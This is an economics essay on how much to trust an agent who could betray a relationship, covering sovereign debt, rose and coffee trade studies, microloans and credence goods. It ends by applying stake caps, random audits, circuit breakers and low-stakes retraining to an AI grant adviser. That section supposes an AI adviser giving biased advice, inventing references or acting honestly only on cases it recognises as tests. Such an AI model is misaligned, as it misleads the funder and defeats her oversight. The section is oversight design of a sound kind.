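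In their explanation, a country repays to keep its access to credit. It borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If it refuses to repay, lenders turn it away, and it has to get through later bad years on its own income. Lenders who understand this will not let the debt grow beyond the point where refusing becomes the better choice. According to Adam and Grill, a common theme in the research that followed is that the prospect of later default limits how much a country can borrow now. Other things being equal, a country with very unstable income can therefore borrow more than one with steady income, because it would lose more without credit.

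### A limit that is "not too tight"

Suppose a trader has no money of his own. At the start of each round he borrows to buy stock, and at the end he sells it and owes the loan plus 5.26% interest. His profit after interest is the square root of the loan, so a loan of 100 earns him 10 and a loan of 400 earns him 20. His discount factor is 0.95. If he fails to repay, nobody lends to him again, and we assume for now that he then stops trading.

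When the debt falls due, the borrower compares it with the profits he would make from the next round on, which have a present value of 19 times one round's profit.

| Loan each round | Debt due | Profit each round | Value today of future profits | Does he repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 10 | 190 | Yes |
| 326 | 343 | 18.05 | 343 | Just barely |
| 400 | 421 | 20 | 380 | No |

The largest safe loan is 326. A limit of 100 would also prevent default, but it is stricter than necessary, since a trader who owes 105 has 190 to lose. *Efficiency, Equilibrium, and Asset Pricing with Risk of Default* (Alvarez and Jermann, 2000) models a whole economy with debt limits that are "not too tight", meaning that they allow the largest debt a borrower would still choose to repay. Competition pushes lenders towards such limits, because a lender who stopped at 100 would lose the trader's business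 to one who offered more.

Today's limit also depends on the limits the trader expects in future. If he expects to borrow only 100 a round from now on, his future profits are worth 190. He will then repay at most 190 today, so a lender can safely lend him about 180. If he expects no future credit, no loan is safe. A lender who lends him 326 and then announces that the limit will fall to 100 gives him a reason to default on the 343 he owes.

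In Alvarez and Jermann's model, people whose incomes rise and fall want to insure one another. Those having a good year are supposed to pay those having a bad one, so walking away is most attractive in a good year. Limits on borrowing prevent default, but they also reduce how much risk people can share. The limits also lower interest rates, because some people who want to borrow more cannot.

### What if the borrower keeps the money?

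The trader's limit of 326 holds only if he can't trade without a lender. But when he decides whether to repay, he has 343. If he keeps it, he can buy 326 of stock and spend the other 17. At the end of the next round he has his usual profit and no debt, so he can buy the same stock again and keep the 17 that would have gone on interest. He is 17 better off in every round from now on, which is worth 343 today. That equals the whole debt, and he loses nothing by defaulting because he no longer needs a lender.

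The same argument works for any loan, so a lender who foresees it will not lend to him at all. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, made this objection to the theory that countries repay to keep their reputations. They assume that a government can save with foreign banks at the market rate of return, and perhaps insure itself against bad years, even if it has defaulted. At some point, a country with a large debt would then do better to save the next repayment instead of making it, and draw on those savings in bad years. They conclude that, under fairly general conditions, a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to a small country.

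The objection is strongest when the relationship provides only money. The adviser in the running example would lose his future fees by stealing 100, and the stolen money would not replace them. But the objection would apply to an adviser who could use what he stole, such as a client list, to set up a business that pays him as much as she does.

Bulow and Rogoff answer that lenders need other sanctions. If a court could cost the trader 150 by seizing his goods, a debt of up to 150 would be safe even if he never needed to borrow again. But their earlier paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1986), showed that the size of a threatened penalty can be misleading, because countries with large debts bargain with their lenders and end up repaying only part of what they owe. A harsher threat may not help the lenders at all, presumably because both sides expect to settle before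 anyone imposes the penalty. A rise in world interest rates can even help the borrower by making lenders more impatient to settle.

Others reply that a defaulter may not be able to use the money as freely as Bulow and Rogoff assume. Banks may refuse his deposits or pay him less interest, and suppliers may charge him more because they no longer trust him. If these difficulties cost the trader 5 a round from the next round on, the total loss is worth 95 today, so he would repay a debt of up to 95. That is much less than the 343 he seemed willing to repay when we assumed he would have to stop trading. A lender should therefore estimate how much the borrower would lose by defaulting, given that he would keep the money.

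### When default is excusable

The trader in the table always has the money to repay, but real borrowers sometimes don't. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* argues that lenders distinguish excusable default, caused by the kind of misfortune both sides knew might happen, from a refusal to pay without good reason. Only the refusal damages a country's reputation. The loan then works partly as insurance, because lenders accept smaller payments in bad times in return for larger ones in good times. Adam and Grill find that default can remain a country's best policy even when it has realistic costs.

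A lender who wants to allow for bad luck has to know why a borrower missed a payment. If she punishes every missed payment, she no longer insures borrowers against bad luck, but if she accepts every excuse, they can default whenever they like without losing credit. Researchers who use defaults to learn how much borrowers value a relationship likewise need to separate those who could not pay from those who chose not to. They can also study people who had a clear opportunity to cheat and didn't take it.

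### Roses in Valentine's week

Kenyan rose growers can sell their flowers at auction in the Netherlands or directly to a foreign buyer. Auction prices vary predictably over the year, but most exporters agree a fixed price with their main buyer for the season. Neither side can rely on a court to enforce the deal. A buyer can refuse to pay by claiming that the roses arrived in poor condition, and the roses would die before anyone could check. In one survey, only 32 of 74 growers had a written contract with their main buyer, and few of those contracts covered quantity, quality or delivery dates.

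Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, used this situation to measure what the relationships were worth. Suppose a grower has promised a buyer 100,000 roses at 11 cents each, close to the average weekly order and price in their sample. In the week of Valentine's Day, the same roses would sell for 18 cents each at auction.

- The grower could sell them at auction instead and gain €7,000. If she delivers them anyway, the relationship is worth at least €7,000 to her.
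- Once the buyer has the roses, he could refuse to pay and save €11,000. If he pays, the relationship is worth at least €11,000 to him.

The relationship is worth at least €18,000 to the two sides together, which is what the roses would fetch at auction. Macchiavello and Morjaria could infer this minimum from what the two sides turned down, without knowing either side's costs, patience or plans.

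The study used customs records of every shipment from August 2004 to August 2008 to examine 189 relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers. For each relationship and season, it identified the week when the roses were worth most at auction. In the season before the 2008 violence described below, the minimum value of a relationship averaged 3.84 times its average weekly revenue. The minimum was 2.70 times weekly revenue for the buyer and 1.61 times for the exporter. These add up to more than 3.84, apparently because the exporter's figure does not count negative estimates. The total ranged from less than one week's revenue to more than thirty weeks' revenue.

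#### How far is the minimum from the true value?

The amount a grower turns down is only a minimum for the value of the relationship, because a grower who turns down €7,000 might also have turned down €70,000. To find out how close the minimum was to the true value, Macchiavello and Morjaria looked at what happened when auction prices were unexpectedly high. If a relationship is worth exactly €18,000 and the auction price rises from 18 to 20 cents, 100,000 roses would bring €20,000 at auction, which is more than the relationship is worth, so the two sides can safely trade only 90,000. Quantity should then fall in inverse proportion to the price. If the relationship were worth far more than €18,000, they would have no reason to trade less.

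A 1% rise in the auction price reduced trade by an estimated 0.94%, which is close to what we would expect if the relationships were already at their limits. But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.7%, so the estimate is good evidence that temptation restricted trade, but weaker evidence that the minimum values were nearly exact.

The limits also rose with experience. In relationships that lasted through all three earlier seasons, a 10% increase in past shipments was associated with a value about 6% higher. Macchiavello and Morjaria think buyers were learning which exporters were reliable, but acknowledge that the two sides could also have built up other things that made trading together more valuable.

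#### What exporters did when they couldn't supply everyone

After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, violence broke out in some rose-growing regions. Exporters there reported that, on average, half their workers were missing. To protect their relationships with direct buyers, these exporters cut direct sales by only about 16% while cutting auction sales by about 50%, even though auction prices were higher than most direct buyers were paying.

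The exporters, however, delivered most reliably to buyers who had already received about 500 shipments, and less reliably to both newer and older ones. Newer relationships were worth less, and Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that the oldest buyers were already so confident in the exporter that they would not take a missed delivery during the violence as a sign of unreliability. If so, even a very valuable relationship can give the agent little reason to behave well on a particular occasion, because one failure won't end it.

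### Coffee mills when the price jumps

In the rose study, the two sides avoided temptations that were too large. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (Blouin and Macchiavello, 2019) examines what happens when the temptation grows after the parties have signed. It uses the records of a lender that made 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before the harvest, a mill agrees to sell coffee to a foreign buyer, and the lender advances the mill money based on that agreement. The mill uses the loan to buy coffee from farmers. When the coffee arrives, the buyer repays the lender directly.

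Some of these agreements fix the price in advance, while others let it follow the world market. If the world price rises sharply before delivery, a mill with a fixed price can gain by selling its coffee to someone else. A mill whose price follows the market doesn't have this incentive, so it is a useful comparison.

Blouin and Macchiavello compared the price at delivery with the price the futures market had predicted when the parties signed. When the delivery price was 10% higher than predicted, defaults on fixed-price agreements rose by almost 3 percentage points, while defaults on the other agreements did not rise.

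A higher world price could also force a mill to default by making coffee more expensive to buy from farmers. To rule this out, Blouin and Macchiavello looked at sudden price rises after the harvest, when the mills had already paid the farmers. Mills with fixed-price agreements were about 12 percentage points more likely to default if their delivery was due in the week after such a rise than in the week before. They estimate from these results that 42% to 59% of defaults on fixed-price agreements were *strategic*, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to.

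The researchers could not see the deliveries, so they counted a mill as defaulting if it failed to repay its loan or repaid it very late. This measure misses mills that sold their coffee elsewhere and still repaid on time, but the pattern was the same when the researchers used other signs of a broken agreement. Nearly all the defaulting mills were still in business years later, although they no longer dealt with this lender. The lender was also more likely to end the relationship when a default followed an unexpected price rise, which suggests it could partly tell a strategic default from an unlucky one.

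#### What was the relationship worth to a mill?

Blouin and Macchiavello then used a model to estimate how much each mill valued its relationships with the buyer and the lender. The median estimate was 44% of the contract's value and the mean was 158%. Suppose a mill has agreed to sell its coffee for 100 and would repay its loan whatever it did with the coffee. If its relationships are worth 44, it delivers when the coffee would fetch 130 elsewhere, but not when it would fetch 150.

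A lender should be careful with averages, because a few mills valued their relationships very highly and pulled the mean above the median. If the lender let every mill face a temptation of 158% of its contract, more than half would do better by defaulting.

A lender or buyer who suspects that a mill would default can reduce the temptation by letting the contract price follow the market, but the mill then bears the risk of falling prices, which it would rather avoid. According to the model, 39% of mills gave up some protection against that risk, and 35% could not borrow as much as they could profitably use. The median mill would have produced 19.7% more if its contracts had been perfectly enforced. These figures depend on the model being roughly right, but the evidence that mills default when prices jump doesn't depend on the model.

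### Cheaper loans for borrowers who repay

Both of these studies infer the value of a relationship from how people responded to temptation. A lender can also make the relationship more valuable and see whether borrowers behave better. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, ran such a test with a South African company that made small loans, typically at about 200% annual interest. The median loan was 1,000 rand (then about $150), roughly a third of the median borrower's monthly income. Most loans lasted four months.

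The company already used a form of staged trust, offering cheaper and larger loans to customers who repaid. In 2003 it wrote to 57,533 former customers with good records, and 4,348 of them took out a loan. After the paperwork was complete, branch managers told a randomly chosen 47% of these borrowers that they would get the same reduced interest rate on any further loans for a year if they kept up their repayments. The others got the reduced rate on the current loan only. Nobody knew about the promise before borrowing, so it could not have attracted more reliable people.

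| Measure of default | Average | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the debt overdue in an average month | 9% | Down 1.9 percentage points |
| Share of months with a payment overdue | 22% | Down 2.8 percentage points |
| Share of loans that reached debt collection | 12% | Down 2.5 percentage points |

Promising a lower rate on future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure. Each percentage point off that monthly rate reduced default by about 4%. A lower rate on the current loan had little clear effect.

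The promised discount was worth much less than the debt. It averaged 3.5 percentage points a month, so on a four-month loan of 1,000 rand it would save the borrower at most about 140 rand, and only if he borrowed again. In the past, more than half of customers who had borrowed once borrowed again within a year. Given how small the discount was, it is not surprising that most defaults still happened.

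The promise may have made these borrowers try harder to have the money ready, for example by spending less or working more, rather than made them more willing to hand over money they already had. Karlan and Zinman could not observe why borrowers defaulted, and they assume in their model that people repay if they can. The effect supports the claim that a more valuable future improves conduct, but a lender cannot use it to work out how large a debt a borrower would repay if he could easily walk away. The fingerprinting experiment in Malawi, which made it harder to escape a bad record, has the same limitation.

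### From a resisted temptation to a cap

A client can apply the rose study's reasoning without knowing her adviser's discount factor or what he could earn elsewhere. Suppose he had a chance to steal 100 last year, knew about it, and knew that she would find out. If he turned it down and cares only about his own gains, his expected loss from stealing, δpV, was at least 100. In the running example it was 190, but she can't know that. His refusal is evidence for a cap of 100, but she would be guessing if she set it at 150.

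Even the cap of 100 assumes that his alternatives and her chance of discovering a theft haven't changed since last year. He may also have stayed honest because he hoped to steal more later, like the Indian officials in Olken's lecture.

If a client with one adviser knows that the relationship is worth at least 100 to him, she can find out how much more it is worth only by trusting him with an amount that he will steal. The coffee lender had lent to hundreds of mills, some of which delivered after a price rise while others defaulted, so Blouin and Macchiavello could estimate the mills' limits. A lender can also lend more to a few borrowers, chosen at random, and treat the losses as the cost of learning about the rest.

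Guessing can still be sensible. Suppose raising the cap from 100 to 150 would be worth an extra 5 a round to her, or 100 in total. If he steals, she loses 150 and a relationship worth 285 to her. She should raise the cap only if she thinks the chance of theft is below 100/(100 + 150 + 285), or about 19%. Raising it to 110 would gain her only 20 in total but would still risk the whole relationship, so she would need to think the chance was below about 5%.

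## What is left of the cap when a false judgment may never be found out?

A client whose adviser urges her to settle a lawsuit may never learn whether he meant to help her or the other side was paying him, whereas a lender can see that a payment has not arrived. The cap of 190 in the running example applies only if the client discovers every betrayal before the next round. It is much lower if she misses some betrayals or discovers them late, and lower still if she sometimes dismisses an honest adviser by mistake.

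### Betrayals that usually go unnoticed

If the client discovers a betrayal only with probability p, the adviser's expected loss from it is p times δV, so he stays honest when

g ≤ δpV

| Chance that the client discovers a theft | Largest temptation he will resist | Value to him of stealing 100 every round until caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 190 | 110 |
| 50% | 95 | 210 |
| 10% | 19 | 759 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1,849 |
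| 0% | 0 | 2,200 |

An honest career is worth 200 in every row. If the client discovers one theft in ten, the relationship would have to be worth 1,053 to him, instead of 200, to protect an ordinary stake of 100. If she discovers none, paying him more would make him keener to stay but wouldn't deter theft, because he could steal without losing the relationship.

An adviser whose thefts are never discovered has more to lose than an honest one, because losing the client would end his thefts as well as his fees. Together, his future fees and hidden thefts are worth 2,090 today. If the client also gives him work she can check, a single theft there would cost him that whole sum, so he will do that work impeccably.

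Public authorities also have to deter people they rarely catch. The usual remedy, described in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), is to raise the fine as detection becomes less likely, which works only if offenders can pay it. A client can similarly ask her adviser for a larger bond. But if her only penalty against him is leaving, she cannot raise it, because he loses 190 when she leaves, however rarely she catches him.

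### Betrayals that come to light late

Late discovery also lowers the cap, because the adviser can go on betraying the client until she finds out. If she is certain to find out after ten rounds, taking g in each of those rounds is worth about 8.03g to him today. In return he gives up the relationship from the eleventh round on, which is worth 0.95¹⁰ × 200 = 119.7 today. He stays honest only if g is at most 14.9.

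The same calculation gives a cap of 34 if discovery takes five rounds and 5.6 if it takes twenty.

The client can do better by giving him one slow decision at a time and waiting for the result before giving him another. If his other work offers him nothing to steal, a single betrayal then still costs him 119.7. She could trust him with one slow decision worth 110, though she could not trust him with 20 in every round. But she would have to make the other slow decisions herself or find someone else to make them.

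### Dismissing honest advisers by mistake

Often the client has only a rough sign of dishonesty, such as a bad result. An honest adviser's failure can look just like one caused by inflated confidence, so she will sometimes dismiss an honest adviser. Suppose that in each round she dismisses 10% of advisers who lie and 5% of those who don't.

Lying then adds only 5 percentage points to the adviser's risk of dismissal. That alone would lower the cap to 0.95 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.5. An honest adviser also now has a 5% chance of losing his job every round, so honest work from the next round on is worth 10/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 102.6 instead of 200. The cap is therefore about 4.9, roughly a quarter of the 19 it would be if she caught the same share of liars and never dismissed an honest adviser.

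Polinsky and Shavell derive the first of these effects for fines. If a court wrongly clears a guilty person with probability εA and wrongly convicts an innocent one with probability εC, a person whom the authorities investigate with probability p breaks the law when

g > (1 − εA − εC)pf

where f is the fine. Both errors weaken deterrence. A wrongful conviction does so because people gain less from obeying the law if they may have to pay the fine anyway. In their basic model the size of the fine does not depend on these errors. The client's penalty is the loss of future work, so her mistakes also make the penalty smaller.

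A more forgiving client can therefore have a higher cap. If she relaxes her standard so that she dismisses 5% of liars and 1% of honest advisers, she catches half as many liars as before, but the cap rises from 4.9 to 6.4.

### Goods that buyers can't judge even after use

Economists have studied uncheckable judgments mostly as *credence goods*, a term Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A buyer can judge a shirt before buying it and a wine after drinking it. If a mechanic replaces her engine, she can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have been enough.

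In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish several ways a mechanic can cheat. *Undertreatment* is a repair too small to solve the problem, *overtreatment* is a bigger repair than the car needs, and *overcharging* is billing for work he did not do. The driver usually notices undertreatment because the car still doesn't work, but the other two leave her with a working car and a larger bill. With some goods, buyers can't observe even the result, as when people pay extra for tuna caught without harming dolphins but cannot taste the difference.

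Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This suggests that surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who can judge the advice, although doctors' families may also be healthier or more wary of surgery.

In their model, buyers do not need to judge the advice if the market meets certain conditions. It can do so through *liability*, which requires the expert to solve the buyer's problem, or *verifiability*, which lets the buyer see what work he did, though not whether she needed it. Suppose a small repair costs the mechanic 2 and a large one costs him 6. If he charges 6 for the small repair and 10 for the large one, he earns 4 either way and gains nothing by recommending the wrong repair. When p is zero, the client can't penalize betrayal,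 but she may be able to remove the gain from it, which is the only kind of protection the condition g ≤ δpV still allows.

### What worked in the laboratory?

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested these ideas in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, an experiment with 936 students. Half of them played sellers, who set prices for a cheap service that cost them 2 to provide and an expensive one that cost them 6. Each buyer had a problem, and half the time only the expensive service would solve it. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer. The seller knew which service the buyer needed, but the buyer knew only the prices. If they didn't trade, each earned 1.6.

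The students played for sixteen rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. Sellers were anonymous in some sessions, while in others buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, which gave sellers a chance to build a reputation. The table covers the sessions where buyers could not choose their seller. The gains are the two sides' earnings above what they would have made without trading, as a share of the maximum possible.

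| What the rules prevented | Gains, anonymous sellers | Gains, recognisable sellers | Undertreatment, anonymous sellers | Undertreatment, recognisable sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 27% | 53% | 56% |
| Overcharging (verifiability) | 16% | 30% | 60% | 38% |
| Undertreatment (liability) | 84% | 72% | None | None |
| Both | 81% | 71% | None | None |

Liability had by far the largest effect. Buyers who knew that the service would solve their problem traded 82% of the time, compared with 45% when there were no rules. Sellers still overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could, but this mostly moved money from buyers to sellers. The experiment enforced liability by making undertreatment impossible, and the results may differ when a victim has to sue. Dulleck and colleagues note that liability is hard to enforce where nobody can prove the outcome. For example, a court cannot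 easily establish whether a patient is still in pain.

Verifiability achieved almost nothing, although the theory predicted it would work as well as liability. Sellers chose prices that made the two services equally profitable only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earn the seller 4 on the cheap service and 2 on the expensive one, so he gains by undertreating. Even when profits were equal, sellers supplied the expensive service to about 40% of the buyers who didn't need it. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 either way, while the buyer earns 6 from the cheap service and 2 from the expensive one. So removing the financial incentive to cheat does not always make an adviser honest, although this evidence comes from few cases.

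Reputation did little to improve sellers' conduct. None of the differences in the table between anonymous and recognisable sellers is statistically significant in a direct comparison. When there were no rules, buyers who could recognise sellers traded more often (63% of the time instead of 45%), and sellers overcharged them less often (62% instead of 88%). But undertreatment did not fall, and these buyers averaged 0.75 a round, less than half what they would have made by staying out. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made buyers too trusting.

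This experiment was a hard test for reputation. Everyone knew that the game would end after sixteen rounds, buyers saw only their own history, and they met each seller four times on average. Theory predicts that reputation has no effect under these conditions, even if buyers discover all cheating. But Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation had a large effect. Every buyer in that experiment needed the high quality and so noticed at once if a seller supplied the low one. Dulleck and colleagues offer this difference in detection as one possible explanation for the different results, as we would expect from the condition with p.

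Buyers in the experiment also had more information than they would have about a fully uncheckable judgment. They always learned whether their problem had been solved, whereas the client who settles her lawsuit does not.

About 27% of anonymous sellers supplied the right service in all sixteen rounds, although no rule required it and no buyer could reward them for it. Honest advisers therefore exist even where the relationship deters nothing, but they are hard to find.

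### When do random audits restore the cap?

A client who can't check every judgment may be able to check some of them thoroughly. Suppose she audits a fraction *a* of the adviser's judgments, and an audit exposes a false one with probability *s*. The chance of detecting a false judgment is *a* × *s*, which has to be at least 100/190, or about 53%, to protect a stake of 100.

To protect a stake of 100, she has to audit slightly more than half of his judgments if an audit always reveals a false one. If audits expose only four false judgments in five, she has to audit about two thirds. If they expose only half, even auditing every judgment isn't enough. Smaller stakes need far fewer audits. With perfect audits, checking one judgment in nineteen is enough to protect a stake of 10.

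These figures assume that the adviser cannot tell which judgments she will audit. Suppose she audits 60% overall, which looks sufficient, but he has noticed that she audits 90% of investment decisions and only 30% of insurance decisions. The caps are then 171 for investments and 57 for insurance, so he handles investments honestly and steals 100 on an insurance decision. She should choose what to audit after he has committed himself, and he shouldn't be able to predict her choice from the subject, the size of the decision or the time of year.

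If she can audit only one judgment in ten, and he can't predict which, the cap is 19 on every judgment, so she can't trust him with a stake of 100. She would do better to audit every decision of one kind, tell him so, and use him only for those. That protects a stake of 100 as long as the work still pays him at least 5.3 a round. Polinsky and Shavell mention a similar proposal for tax authorities, which might concentrate their audits on people whose surnames begin with certain letters.

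An audit must also establish whether the judgment was false. Government audits of Indonesian road projects found many missing receipts but little provable theft, so they fell short of that standard even when every village expected an audit.

One way to detect a false judgment is to establish the right answer in advance. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review several undercover tests that do this in *Credence goods in the literature*. In one, a patient already known to need no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. An ordinary patient could not have caught these dentists, even after the treatment. In another test, researchers in India posed as customers for life insurance, and agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time.

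A client could test her adviser in the same way, by occasionally slipping in a question she has already had answered elsewhere. The test question has to look like a real one, or he will be honest only on the tests. She should be slow to dismiss him over one wrong answer. The dental study counted every recommendation as unnecessary treatment, though some of the 50 dentists may have made an honest mistake. The studies measured how common bad advice is, not how much of it the threat of such tests would prevent.

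### Are the most important judgments the hardest to audit?

One objection is that audits work best where the client needs them least. An audit can show her whether her adviser added up a column of figures correctly, but not what a court would have decided if she had refused to settle.

Some large judgments are easier to audit than small ones because more money is available for the job. An audit that costs 50 makes no sense for a decision worth 20, but it is cheap for one worth 10,000. A city about to build a bridge can pay a second team of engineers to repeat all the calculations.

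More money doesn't help detect a false judgment if the missing fact is what would have happened otherwise, or if competent experts would still disagree after seeing all the evidence. Large decisions probably have these problems more often than small ones. They tend to be rare and unlike one another, which makes it hard to invent a convincing test case with a known answer, and many take years to show results. These problems, rather than importance itself, make the objection right about many important judgments.

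The client can still audit parts of such a judgment. Advice to settle a lawsuit depends on what the documents say, how courts decided similar cases and what a trial would cost, and another lawyer could check all of these. Polinsky and Shavell similarly distinguish punishing harm from punishing the dangerous act that may lead to it. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million spill, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as much as a $10 million fine for the spill. The smaller fine is easier to collect, and the authorities can impose it without waiting for an accident. Similarly, a client can dismiss her adviser for misreporting a court decision without ever learning whether settling was a mistake.

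But an adviser who knows which parts of his advice she can check will be careful with those and cheat elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory whose pollution depends on whether it has installed a filter and how well it cleans the filter. If inspectors can verify only that the filter is there, the factory has too little reason to clean it. Similarly, a lawyer can report every earlier case accurately and still weigh them in favour of whoever is paying him. If nine out of ten dishonest recommendations would require a false statement that she could check, he can choose the tenth, for which p is zero.

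Checking parts of the work can also distort honest advice. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when inspectors measure care imperfectly, people often take more precautions than they should, to reduce the risk of a wrongful penalty. An honest adviser facing imperfect checks may likewise recommend whatever would be easiest to defend.

The client might instead look for a pattern across many judgments. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) discusses experiments in which people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number, except that a six pays nothing. Nobody can check a single report, but the experimenters know how often each number should come up, so they can tell from the combined reports that some people are lying. Someone who rolls sixty times should get about ten fives, so someone who reports twenty-five fives is almost certainly lying.

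This method is much weaker for the client. She doesn't know how often an honest adviser would tell people to settle, and the other advisers she could compare him with may share his bias. Liars can also make themselves harder to spot. Fries notes that some people in these experiments falsely report a four when a five would pay more, perhaps because a four looks less suspicious. Most importantly, the method detects only frequent lying, so it would miss an adviser who lies once in sixty judgments, on the one that matters most.

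When a false judgment may never be found out, the client has to rely on the adviser's character or on his having nothing to gain. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe separating doctors from pharmacies as a way to limit such gains, since a doctor who earns nothing from selling drugs has less reason to prescribe too many. The client can likewise pay a flat fee and refuse to use anyone who takes commissions. But she can't rule out a secret payment from the other side in her lawsuit, and that payment is likely to be largest when the decision matters most.

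If she is relying on his character, she is making a bet. Suppose she loses 100 on each decision if he is dishonest. If one adviser in ten is dishonest, honest help has to be worth more than 11.1 to her to justify the bet. If 53% are dishonest, matching the rate of undertreatment in the experiment without any rules, it has to be worth more than 113. A smaller stake reduces what she can lose on each decision, but her odds are the same in the hundredth round as in the first because she never learns whether he betrayed her.

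## How could a stake cap govern decisions delegated to an AI system?

Someone who hands judgments to an AI system takes much the same risk as a client who can never check her adviser. Unlike the client, she can test the system on hundreds of old cases before trusting it with a new one, and its developer can retrain it if it goes wrong. But the system may be running as a hundred copies at once, a new version may replace it next month, and it isn't obvious who loses anything if she stops using it.

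### A scheme for a research funder

Suppose the director of a foundation that funds scientific research uses an AI adviser to read applications and recommend which to fund. An ordinary grant is 100, and outside experts have time to re-examine one recommendation in ten. The AI's developer earns 10 on each recommendation and has a discount factor of 0.95, so the director's future business is worth 190 to it today. She most fears that the developer has biased the advice towards applicants who will share the money with it. To be safe, she assumes the developer would gain the whole grant from a bad recommendation.

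She first sorts decisions by how much she could lose and whether she could undo them. The size of a grant is only a rough guide. If she pays 100 in five equal instalments and can stop after a bad progress report, she risks only 20 at a time. But a grant of 20 for work on a dangerous virus could do far more than 20 worth of harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, recommends stricter controls when nobody can undo a task's effects. For example, sending an email needs more control than drafting one.

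Users seem to sort tasks this way already. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an AI agent for five everyday tasks. The students trusted the agent least, at 3.1 out of 5, when it emailed a professor, and their wish to approve the email first averaged 4.65 out of 5. Checking that a graded assignment was ready to submit carried higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the result. Five tasks are too few, though, to separate a worry about irreversible actions from a dislike of looking foolish in front of a professor.

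Next the director estimates p, the chance that she would detect bad advice, which depends on how frequent and how good the audits are. She can measure their quality by mixing in recommendations that she has deliberately spoiled. If the experts catch 40 out of 50, their success rate is about 80%, though with so few trials the true rate could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At 80%, p is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.

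The largest temptation the developer will resist is then 0.08 × 190 = 15.2, so at this audit rate the adviser should decide only on grants of up to about 15. Larger grants need a higher chance of an audit. If she makes that chance proportional to the size of the grant, each audit protects grants worth 0.8 × 190 = 152 in total, however that total is divided. Ten audits a year can protect a hundred grants of 15, or fifteen grants of 100 if each has a 66% chance of an audit, as long as her business is still worth 190 to the developer.

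| Decision | Most she could lose | Can she undo it? | What the adviser may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications by subject | Almost nothing | Yes | Act alone |
| A grant of 15 | 15 | No | Decide, with a one-in-ten chance of an audit |
| A grant of 100, paid at once | 100 | No | Decide, with a two-in-three chance of an audit |
| Closing a laboratory | Possibly far more than its budget | No | Gather evidence for the people who decide |

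She also needs a limit on her total exposure, because small losses add up while audits miss them. With a limit of 15.2 per grant, a system that always gave bad advice would cost her 190 on average before an audit exposed it. Auditing more or less often wouldn't change this average, because the limit per grant would change in proportion. But there is a 5% chance that the first 36 bad recommendations would all go undetected, which would cost her about 550. Ten audits a year would deter the developer from cheating on grants totaling up to 1,520, but if losing 1,000 would close the foundation, she should set the yearly total well below 1,000.

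The adviser's record can justify a higher limit only if it includes tests on larger decisions. After 300 recommendations and 30 clean audits, the director can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 12% of its recommendations are bad, and only for grants of the size it has handled. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A clean record also doesn't change p or the 190 that the director's business is worth, so the developer's incentives still support a limit of 15.

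Better evidence would come from testing the adviser on past funding rounds with large grants, where experts already know which applications were unsound. An AI system can work through hundreds of these cases in the time a human adviser would need for a few, but the results are informative only if the system can't distinguish the cases from live decisions.

Finally, she decides in advance what will lower the limit. If an audit finds an invented reference or a hidden payment, she suspends every copy until the developer finds the cause. If it finds an ordinary misjudgment, she halves the limit and audits more often until she knows whether it recurs. A suspension costs the developer less than losing her for good, so it deters less, but she can use it on weaker evidence. Tomašev and colleagues would automate this step with "circuit breakers", which cancel an agent's permissions, including any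 it has passed on to other agents, as soon as its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour.

### Correcting the system instead of deterring the developer

The limit of 15 works because the developer wants to keep the director as a customer. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have described another way small stakes can help, one that doesn't depend on anyone wanting to keep her business.

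They call a setting *low-stakes* if no small group of decisions matters much. Only the system's average conduct matters, over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may give bad advice for a while if the applications change or it develops a fault, but retraining on its recent decisions corrects it before the losses become serious.

The formal version uses three quantities:

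- ρ is the most that any one decision can cost.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on any one of them takes effect.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always did what people intended, from growing faster than in proportion to

ρk√T

If ρ is 15 and retraining takes 40 decisions to have an effect, a new fault can cost up to 600 before anyone corrects it. Because the allowed total loss grows with √T, a hundred times as many decisions would allow only ten times the total loss, and the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove results of this kind for some simple learning problems. For neural networks, which most modern AI systems use, this is a reasonable expectation but has not been proved. The result is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.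 A foundation that gives away 100,000 can absorb a loss of 600 much more easily than one that gives away 1,000.

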